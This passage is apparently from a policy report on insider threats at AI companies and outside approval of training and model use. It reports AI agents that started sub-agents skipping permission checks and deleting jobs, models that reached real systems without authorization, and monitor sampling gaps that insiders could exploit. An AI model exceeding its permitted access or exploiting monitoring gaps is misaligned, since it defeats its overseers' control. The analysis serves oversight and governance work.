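
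The trust comes closest to an independent approver, but in most cases it learns of a decision after the chief executive has made it. It has more power over outside reviews of the Risk Reports, since it can demand one and must approve the reviewers. As of the August report, it hadn't asked for one, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi.

### A recommended limit on the chief executive

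Version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy, which took effect in July 2026, addresses the problem of leaders who control the approvers. Its provisions on this apply once AI can replace all of a company's research staff at a competitive cost, or has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems will reach this point as soon as early 2027.

Anthropic recommends that, at that point, a developer should show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't get much help in causing a catastrophe. It expects this to require a policy on internal use and strong measures to stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from evading it. The recommendation goes well beyond theft and explicitly covers internal tools with fewer restrictions and unauthorized changes to models.

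This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following it alone, because if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That is a stronger argument against pausing development alone than against limiting the chief executive. Requiring an outsider's consent before the chief executive uses an unrestricted model might cause a delay of a few hours, which is unlikely to change which developer leads.

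Anthropic makes two conditional promises. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay its work until it has that argument or loses its lead. If every competitor near that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions. Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless.

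The recommended limits could also be weak in practice. A company may choose compartmentalization, controls, monitoring or a mix, and none of these requires an approver whom the chief executive can't dismiss. Under Anthropic's current procedure, the chief executive would also help judge whether the limits on the chief executive were good enough.

Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it anonymously. At least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive, although the board gets a quarterly update on all reports.

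### What Anthropic's monitoring misses

Anthropic uses an automated supervisor to check what staff do with a model after they get access to it. In February 2026, it covered more than 90% of employees. A small minority had opted out, for example because they handled customers' data.

By August, coverage depended heavily on how an employee used the model. For the most common coding tools, one monitor read all of the model's output that included extended reasoning, and another read a quarter of the important actions along with the requests behind them. The second monitor read 0.2% of the traffic from other programs that let the model use tools, and 0.02% of everything else.

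An insider can choose the route with less monitoring. If someone sends 100 requests and each has a 0.2% chance of being selected for monitoring, there is an 18% chance that at least one is selected. At 0.02%, that chance falls to 2%. The output-only monitor covers more, but its input doesn't include the employee's request. Both monitors mainly check for a model acting against its users' wishes, so they might miss one that faithfully helps a dishonest employee.

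The August report describes an incident that the monitoring didn't cover because the employee's AI use wasn't logged. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone, so they might not have noticed if an agent had copied a file instead. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but some employees and some work on sensitive clusters remain unmonitored.

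Early in 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to evade the monitoring. Anthropic reports that the monitors caught most of the moderately difficult attacks but almost none that used the tester's best strategy. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to find such weaknesses because they don't know the details, which appear only in unredacted versions of its reports. But under the scaling policy, at least 200 employees must receive each unredacted Risk Report, and until July 2026 the policy required sharing it with all regular-clearance staff. Sharing the report widely creates more potential witnesses, but it also lets a dishonest employee learn what the monitors miss.

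### How someone changed Grok's instructions

The clearest public test of a review rule at an AI company involved a chatbot's standing instructions, not model weights or training. Early on May 14, 2025, someone changed the instructions for xAI's chatbot, Grok, on the social network X. Grok then began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours. The next day, xAI said that the change was unauthorized and that someone had circumvented its review process. It didn't name the person or explain how they had done it.

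xAI therefore already had a rule requiring review, but a person could still change Grok's instructions without that review. The company had received a warning three months earlier, when Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder said at the time that an employee had made the change without asking anyone.

A second approver would probably have stopped the May change if the software had blocked unapproved changes. The instruction was in ordinary English and plainly political, so a reviewer could have seen the problem just by reading it. Enforced review would have helped less if the person behind the change could give the reviewer orders, and xAI hasn't disclosed whether they could.

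xAI promised checks to prevent staff from changing the instructions without review, a monitoring team working around the clock, and publication of the instructions. Publication lets outsiders act as witnesses, provided that the published text is what Grok actually uses. None of this would reveal the same bias if someone trained it into the weights, where there is no sentence for a reviewer to read.

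### How contractors reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors were using its models without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes the company's account. A few people at firms that label training data had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to a model. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took weights or customer data.

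Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* describes what may be the same incident. According to the article, a group used shared accounts and keys belonging to vendors, reportedly to try out the models and not to cause harm.

The two-person rule for weights didn't apply because the contractors ran the model without touching its weights. Published accounts don't reveal whether anyone had to approve the key or the decision to offer Mythos Preview through that platform. A second approver couldn't have helped once the contractors had a working key, but might have helped earlier by asking why a data-labelling platform needed an unreleased model and who else could reach it. Tying each key to a named person and an approved computer would probably have helped more.

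From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons were off for all traffic from these vendors, about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. An approver might easily have agreed to a request that only named the setting, but would have had good reason to object if the request had listed both effects.

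In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents that approval alone would have done little to prevent. It was deliberately testing models without their hacking safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured, so the models could reach the internet, and they gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A careful approver would probably have allowed the test because it was supposed to be isolated. As at Bybit, the approver needed to check the actual setup, for example by trying to connect to an outside website before the test began. Thezvi points out that Anthropic found the problem only in a large review of past tests, after similar trouble at OpenAI.

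### How much the disclosures can prove

Anthropic's record looks worse than its competitors' partly because Anthropic publishes more. The Next Web notes that no rival has released anything comparable about its own safeguards. Ranking the five companies by their known failures would therefore favor those that disclose less.

Even the fullest disclosures come from the company they describe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes the Risk Reports as valuable but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Outside review has been limited so far. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right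 to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. They expect different terms in future, since Anthropic has promised to give deeper access to evaluators who work inside the company.

Anthropic's scaling policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its procedures. That check could confirm that a second person approved each request without testing whether any approver would have refused a bad one.

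No company in the table has published a test in which two employees tried to get around an approval rule together. Anthropic hires outside experts to attack its systems, and METR's exercise tested its monitoring, but neither tested whether an approver would help a colleague get around a rule. The published record is therefore reasonably good evidence that some rules exist, weak evidence that they would stop a lone insider, and almost no evidence about collusion or a dishonest chief executive.

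Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some of this secret, since a thief could use a list of exceptions to a two-person rule to decide where to start. Delaney and colleagues suggest sending most information about insider threats to regulators in confidence. Some figures, though, would give an attacker little help. A company could publish how many requests for access to weights its approvers received, how many they refused, and how many fake requests they caught, without revealing who the approvers were or how the system worked.

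## Laws and proposals that place an approver outside the company

A chief executive can overrule an approver who works for the company, so a safeguard against a dishonest leader needs an approver the leader doesn't control. That outsider also needs to know about a training run and have the power to stop it. The answer needs to come quickly, because the company will soon find ways around a rule that delays it for three months.

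Five kinds of outsider could do the job:

| Approver | Power to stop the company | Access to facts | Speed | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board or trust | Can dismiss the chief executive, or replace the directors who can | Mostly what managers report | Hours to days | Investors and staff |
| Partner company | Whatever its contract gives it | Good if its engineers run the model | Hours to days | Its own profit from the model |
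| Outside evaluators | Usually none | Good if they have the access of an employee | Days for a question, weeks for a full test | The developer that chooses and pays them |
| Regulator | Whatever a statute gives it | Can demand documents, but may lack expertise | Days to months | Lobbyists, and the politicians who appoint its head |
| Several governments | Whatever a treaty or a shared lock gives them | Poor without inspectors | Weeks, unless they prepare in advance | Rivalry with one another |

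Evaluators tend to have the facts but no power, and regulators the reverse, so some proposals combine the two.

### Boards and trusts

A board can fire the chief executive, but this power is hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. A month later, OpenAI published a safety framework that let the board reverse leadership's decisions, according to ETV Bharat. This narrower power is more practical because directors can refuse one release without putting the company at risk.

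The Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic can choose a majority of the company's directors. The terms Anthropic described in 2023 let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. A chief executive who wanted to weaken the trust would therefore need the investors' help, which is a real obstacle, but the trust might not survive a dispute with the investors themselves.

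Directors also need their own source of information. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed an accord at the White House that addresses this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all the others. The committee must make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord doesn't require the committee's consent before a company trains or uses a model, and it creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

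### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI and put its models into products such as Bing. The two companies reviewed new models through a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) explains that they agreed on capability thresholds, and that any model reaching one needed a review before its first release or its use in further products. They set up the process in 2021 and used it for several models, including GPT-4.

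Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to a New Yorker investigation summarized in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. When The New York Times reported the test in 2024, Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed that small trials had used an early version of the model before the board reviewed them.

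The board couldn't prevent this because Microsoft already had a working copy of the model, and the board's approval was required by procedure but not enforced by software. If Microsoft's computers could have decrypted the weights only for programs that both companies had signed, its engineers would have needed the developer's signature to run the test. The case also shows that a partner isn't always the more cautious party, since the developer advised against the test and the partner went ahead.

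A leader can also avoid a review by deciding that it isn't necessary. In May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her account that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered no. The reviewers should decide which models need a review, and the company should tell them about every model, including those it considers exempt.

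Even if the Deployment Safety Board's review had been perfectly enforced, it would have left a large gap. The board reviewed releases, so an executive could have misused a model inside the company without its approval.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work alongside the staff might notice such misuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. One of his proposals was that companies admit evaluators with "employee-like access", and Anthropic has since begun working with some.

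Outside evaluators are usually compared to bank examiners, who work on site and check whether a bank follows its rules. Parekh (2026), a newsletter writer who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, finds this the most familiar part of Amodei's plan. But a bank can't send its examiners away, and their regulator can give the bank orders. An evaluator whose access depends on a contract with the developer has neither protection, though the evaluator could still warn the public or a regulator if the contract allows it.

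### What the law requires now

Current laws say much more about reporting than about permission:

| Law | Internal use | Insiders | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Companies assess catastrophic risks and send summaries to the state | Companies explain how they protect unreleased weights from insiders | No advance approval; fines afterwards |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | No advance approval; fines afterwards |
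| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Covers risks during development, but its reach over models that never go on sale is open to dispute | Code includes insiders among the threats to plan for | Regulator can restrict or withdraw a model from the European market |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law doesn't require a two-person rule, but if a company writes one into its framework, breaking it violates the law and carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The company's leaders can still weaken or remove the rule, but they must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

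The penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company of that size, so it probably wouldn't deter a leader who expected to gain a great deal of power, though the publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

The law's definitions fit accidents and outside attackers better than a dishonest chief executive. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and must arise in certain ways, such as through a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An executive who personally directs a model to hack a rival is arguably providing that oversight. The company must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury.

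SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks and report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. Officers and directors receive regular updates on the reports, except any officer or director accused in a report.

The New York legislature's original RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the text close to California's law. New York will require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. New York will also have a dedicated office to oversee the companies.

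The European Union has the strongest power to block a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to the most capable general-purpose models, order them off the market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, calls for background checks on people who could gain access to unreleased weights. Signatories must report a serious security breach, such as stolen weights, within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

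That power would still do little to stop a leader who wants a model for private use, because the leader loses little if the Commission bans its sale. The AI Act also exempts some research and development before a model reaches the market. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, examined more than 20 passed and proposed American and European legal texts. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. A court might agree that "deploy" covers internal use, but probably only after the company had used the model.

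Federal policy in the United States relies on voluntary cooperation. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2, 2026, under which companies can submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before its public release. This process does not cover models that a company never releases.

Reporting can prevent some misuse, because a leader who hides misuse by signing a false report takes a legal risk and may need other people to lie too. But a report may come too late. If a company sends California a summary every three months, an executive could use a model for a two-week cyberattack and finish long before the next summary is due.

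### Proposals for limits on leaders

Writing for Forethought in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed safeguards that would constrain even an AI developer's chief executive. They want security that is "robust against senior executives", so that no leader can give a model a secret loyalty or use one without its guardrails. Developers would audit the model, its training data and the training code for secret loyalties, and several independent groups would try to make the model break its rules. Developers would also tell outsiders how they were using their computing power, which would make a large project harder to hide.

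Another of their recommendations, which involves no veto, is for developers to share their most capable systems with several independent groups so that no small group has exclusive access. Auditors with an equally strong model would have a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty. Sharing a model also gives more people a chance to misuse it, so this works best if the other groups get monitored access rather than a copy of the weights.

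Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures on the way to seizing power. But it argues that a leader can't single-handedly remove government oversight, and that even powerful people have reason to accept such limits now, while none of them knows who would otherwise end up in control.

Apollo Research's proposals for internal use start with a policy on who may use an advanced model and under what conditions. The policy would give more access to people who need it and might require security clearances. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions to use a model inside the company, and an Internal Deployment Team would help enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review. Before internal use began, the company would give selected staff and government agencies a description of the model's abilities and safeguards.

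This would catch the requests that the Deployment Safety Board never saw. However, Apollo addresses its recommendations to companies, and a chief executive who can dismiss the overseeing board's members controls that board. The proposal would restrain a leader more if some members came from outside the company and the company's software wouldn't start a model without the board's signature.

Apollo also compares AI with other dangerous work, including research on biological agents and toxins. American law on the most dangerous pathogens is a useful precedent because it requires permission even for work that never leaves the laboratory. A private laboratory must register, the FBI screens everyone who will have access, and the people who own or control the laboratory also need approval. A similar law for AI could require a chief executive to get outside permission before using an unrestricted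 model.

### Permission to train

Some proposals would require permission before training. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley suggested that an independent body license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. But licensing a company provides little scrutiny of any one training run, and a licensed company could still plant a secret loyalty in a model. If each large run needed approval, the outside approver could check the manifest for that run.

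Amodei's plan of November 2026 comes close to this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and control over the pace of the most capable models. Parekh describes how they would work:

- Companies would assess each frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally.
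- Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks.
- The government could block an internal training run as well as a release.
- A qualified agency would stop models that reached certain capabilities without matching safety and security.

Parekh calls the combination close to "a license to train". It would give an outsider both the facts and the power to refuse, which no American law does now. The speed limit would also make a company wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. According to Parekh, Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

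The plan is still an outline, and it focuses more on dangerous models than on dishonest leaders. A run could pass all four kinds of test and still produce a model that secretly favours the chief executive. An embedded evaluator who could compare the training data with the approved manifest would have a better chance of noticing this. The plan would also need a rule for small runs, because they can be enough to plant a secret loyalty.

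OpenAI published its own essay on the same day. Parekh reports that it calls for shared limits on how capable AI systems become but specifies no government role or means of enforcement, so a company that broke a limit would face only its competitors' disapproval.

### Chips that need several signatures

Hardware could enforce an outside approver's refusal that a company might otherwise ignore. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested in January 2025 that industrial AI chips should stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Each set of signatures would work for every chip in the world, so the signers couldn't keep a favoured company's chips running while shutting down a rival's.

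This design is a general brake for emergencies. It can't approve one training run and refuse another. A more selective chip would accept large jobs only with a signature for that particular job. It might work like this:

1. The developer sends the run's manifest to a regulator and to another approver, perhaps a second government.
2. Each approver checks the manifest and signs its fingerprint.
3. A tamper-resistant part of each chip checks the signatures.
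4. Without them, the chips refuse to work together in groups above a set size.

Selective approval would give up the protection against favouritism in Buterin's design, since the signers could refuse one company's jobs and accept another's.

Requiring every signature also makes an accidental shutdown more likely. Suppose each of three bodies has a 1% chance of failing to sign in a given week because of a technical fault or an internal dispute. If the chips need all three signatures, they stop in about 3% of weeks, or roughly a week and a half each year. If any two signatures are enough, the chips stop about once in 64 years, but no single body can stop them by refusing to sign. Issuing signatures a few weeks ahead would prevent many of the accidental shutdowns, but it would also delay a deliberate one.

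Chips already in data centres don't have this lock, and a government with physical control of locked chips might learn to bypass it. The lock also wouldn't cover runs below the threshold. It suits the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips that a company can't easily hide.

### Delay, leaks and capture

Opponents argue that requiring outside approval would make a careful company fall behind its competitors. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model was "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The risk of falling behind is a good reason to apply such rules to every company at once.

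An approval rule also delays a company far less than a mandatory wait. If a company made 20 covered requests a year and each took a day, it would lose at most 20 days, and usually fewer, because staff can prepare a run while the approvers read the manifest. A 60-day wait delays the company by 60 days no matter how quickly people work.

A national rule might still help foreign competitors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to imitate or steal. This assumes that Chinese progress depends substantially on American models, which is less certain for a company that does its own research. In December, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far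 longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. A rule against covert misuse needs much less time, so a single country could adopt it first.

Outside approvers add to the risk of leaks, because every evaluator or official who can examine a model becomes another insider. Like approvers inside the company, they should get only what the decision requires. A regulator could hold one share of a decryption key without having access to the weights. Evaluators who need deep access should work on the company's premises and follow the same two-person rules as its staff.

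One worry about "capture" is that large companies will shape rules that keep out smaller rivals. In August 2026, the White House discussed a voluntary testing framework with the largest AI companies but didn't publish it, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei wanted to slow an industry race that his company was winning. His motives don't determine whether the plan is good, but they are a reason for someone else to write the details.

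The other worry is that the regulator will approve whatever the companies want. It may hire from them, depend on their experts or fear blame for holding back the industry. Publishing the criteria, the number of requests and the number of refusals would make this easier to detect. Licensed testers create the same risk if developers choose and pay them. The system that researchers tested on Gujarat's pollution auditors would suit these testers better.

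### When the government is the danger

A government could also use its veto to take control. It might refuse a company's next training run until the company gave the security services an unrestricted model, or approve only the runs of a company loyal to the president. In either case, a regulator wouldn't be independent if the president could dismiss its head.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* explains why existing checks may not prevent this. Much military and intelligence work is secret, legislatures often lack the access and expertise to oversee it, and contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping records of what agencies do with their models. Officials and soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, as some South Korean commanders did during the 2024 constitutional crisis, but this check weakens as AI systems replace officials and soldiers.

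The danger is smaller if the regulator can refuse approval but can't run, copy or change a model. Amodei wants the regulator to follow a defined administrative process when deciding whether to block training, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. The law could also require written reasons, allow a quick appeal to a court, and forbid the regulator from demanding access to a model in return for approval. Appeals involving secret evidence would need a judge with the right clearance, which would slow some of them.

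The government's own use of AI needs approvers too. Forethought suggests considering both multi-party authorization for autonomous weapons and limits on how much autonomous force one person can command. If a government runs a central AI project, Forethought wants several groups represented on the governing board, compulsory outside audits, and powers that expire unless lawmakers renew them.

A rule could require both the company and a regulator to approve a large training run or the removal of a model's limits, whichever of them asked for it. If a government agency made the request, a body that answers to the legislature or the courts would also have to agree, because the president might control both the agency and the regulator. Disagreement might sometimes block a useful project, but either side could stop a dangerous model on its own.

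## Measurements of AI systems as the second approver

Approval rules work only if the approvers have time to read the requests. Finding that time is getting harder at leading AI companies, because AI agents now write most of the code and do a growing share of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. At that rate, someone who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024 would now need eight hours. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes. Companies will therefore be tempted to let AI systems approve requests too.

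### How much of the work AI does

The table adds OpenAI's figures from November 2026, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: merged code that Claude wrote | A few percent, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic: AI research and development that Claude led | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
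| OpenAI: tasks of two to four hours that agents finished without help | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
| OpenAI: tasks of four to eight hours that agents finished without help | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 |

The hours given are the time a person would need. In October, OpenAI's agents also ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

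These figures probably overstate how much faster the companies are working. OpenAI's researchers may have become better at choosing tasks that suit agents. At Anthropic, "led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and Claude gave some of the ratings. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert the share of code that AI writes into a gain in speed. But a reviewer's workload depends on the volume of code, because useless lines take as long to read as useful ones.

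The extra volume falls unevenly across the acts an approval rule would guard. A company may still copy its weights to a new site only a few times a year, so people can read those requests. Training runs are more of a problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. It also states that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

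### Three jobs for an AI

An AI can make a request on a person's behalf. The Rundown AI gives an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a failed pipeline, fixed it and tested the fix, but left an engineer to decide whether to deploy it. If that engineer had also given Claude the job, the log would show a request from an agent and an approval from a human, but only one person would have been involved. The company should record whoever started the agent as the requester and have someone else approve. Agents often start other agents, so the company has to record the whole chain back to a person.

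An AI can also screen requests before a human decides. If it only adds notes, a person still reads every request. Its mistakes matter much more if it decides which requests a person sees, because any bad request it passes goes ahead without a person reading it.

An AI system can also give one of the required approvals, so that a two-person rule requires one person and one model. Whether this is safe depends on how many problems the model catches and whether it misses the same ones as the human approver.

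### What an AI reviewer catches

Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer, a Claude model, on past changes and found that reviewing every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its public chatbot site. These bugs had already escaped the engineers and whatever other checks the company used, so the reviewer might catch a larger share of ordinary bugs. It might catch a smaller share of deliberate sabotage, since nobody had tried to hide the bugs in this test.

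Anthropic's account doesn't include the false alarm rate, which a company would need before relying on such a reviewer. Suppose one request in 5,000 is malicious, and an AI screen flags one-third of the malicious requests and 1% of the honest ones. All of these figures except the one-third are invented. Out of 15,000 requests, the screen would flag one of the three malicious ones and about 150 honest ones. A person could read 151 requests carefully, but nobody would see the other two malicious requests. If the screen flagged 10% of honest requests, the person would have about 1,500 to read and would soon learn to expect a false alarm.

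One of Anthropic's monitors checks agents' actions before they happen. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's data, gives a rate of about one blocked action in 47,000 across more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, or over 21,000 blocked actions that month. These live figures show the scale of the monitor's work but not its accuracy. The rate could be low because the agents behave well or because the monitor misses a lot. A company could find out which by having people review a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed, and by planting bad actions to see whether the monitor catches them.

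AI skill also varies widely between tasks. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. This gap is a good reason to test an AI reviewer separately on each kind of request it will handle, although writing code is different from reviewing it.

### When different models make the same mistake

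A second reviewer adds little if it misses whatever the first one missed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then used a standard formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

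k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent judges if r is 0, and to one if r is 1. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. Kohli estimates that panels of people were about twice as independent.

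All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. If a company had accepted the unanimous verdicts in this test and sent every disagreement to a person, that person would have had to read 681 pairs, and 29 unanimous mistakes would still have gone through.

One could object that people also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But Kohli also had the models choose the better of two answers when one was definitely correct, and the nine models were worth only 2.0 on that test. Kohli cautions that code review may be different.

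Other tests also found that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4o is now an old model, but progress may not have reduced the correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, as did models from the same developer.

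In the legal test, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The vote's lower score is less discouraging for a rule that requires every approver to agree, because several weak models can outvote a good one but can't override its refusal. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a lone objection is often worth a person's attention.

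### Whether a different developer's model helps

A company might try to reduce shared mistakes by choosing a reviewer from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models in five families. Both models in a pair judged the same claims, and the researchers counted how often both accepted a false one. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept a false claim is

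p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would happen by chance. The rest comes from shared weaknesses. In one version of the test, which read the models' judgments from their internal activity and not from their written answers, the correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. The next table applies those two correlations to a pair of reviewers who each miss 10% of bad requests, which is an invented rate:

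| Correlation between errors | Both miss a bad request |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 3.3% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 4.2% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10% |

Switching to a reviewer from another model family helps a little, but halving each reviewer's error rate helps more. If two reviewers from the same family each missed 5%, only 2% would get past both. The measured results favoured switching even less. False agreement fell from 9.8% of false claims within families to 8.9% between them, and with another way of reading the models' internal activity it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company should measure the pair it plans to use.

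Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. A company could ask its AI reviewer whether a training run matches its approved manifest and, separately, whether it departs from the manifest. If the reviewer said yes to both, the request would go to a person. The check doesn't catch a reviewer that is consistently wrong, such as one that accepts only the false claim.

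### Two copies of one model

Two copies of the same model come close to the bottom row of that table. They have the same weights, so they have the same knowledge and the same gaps, and they will usually reach the same verdict on a request for the same reason. Model output is often partly random, so the copies may sometimes differ on a borderline case, but an argument that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Approval from the second copy therefore adds little to approval from the first.

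Giving copies of a model different instructions probably won't make them independent. Kohli found that rewording the nine models' instructions hardly changed their independence, and that asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. A company can also start a thousand copies in minutes, so a k-of-n rule should count all copies and close variants of a model as one approver.

An AI reviewer may also be checking work that the same model wrote. Gorbett and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which AI judges preferred their own output. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code and a Claude reviewer checks it. A preference for familiar-looking code could make the reviewer more lenient, and it may also share the writer's blind spots.

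### A reviewer that insiders can alter

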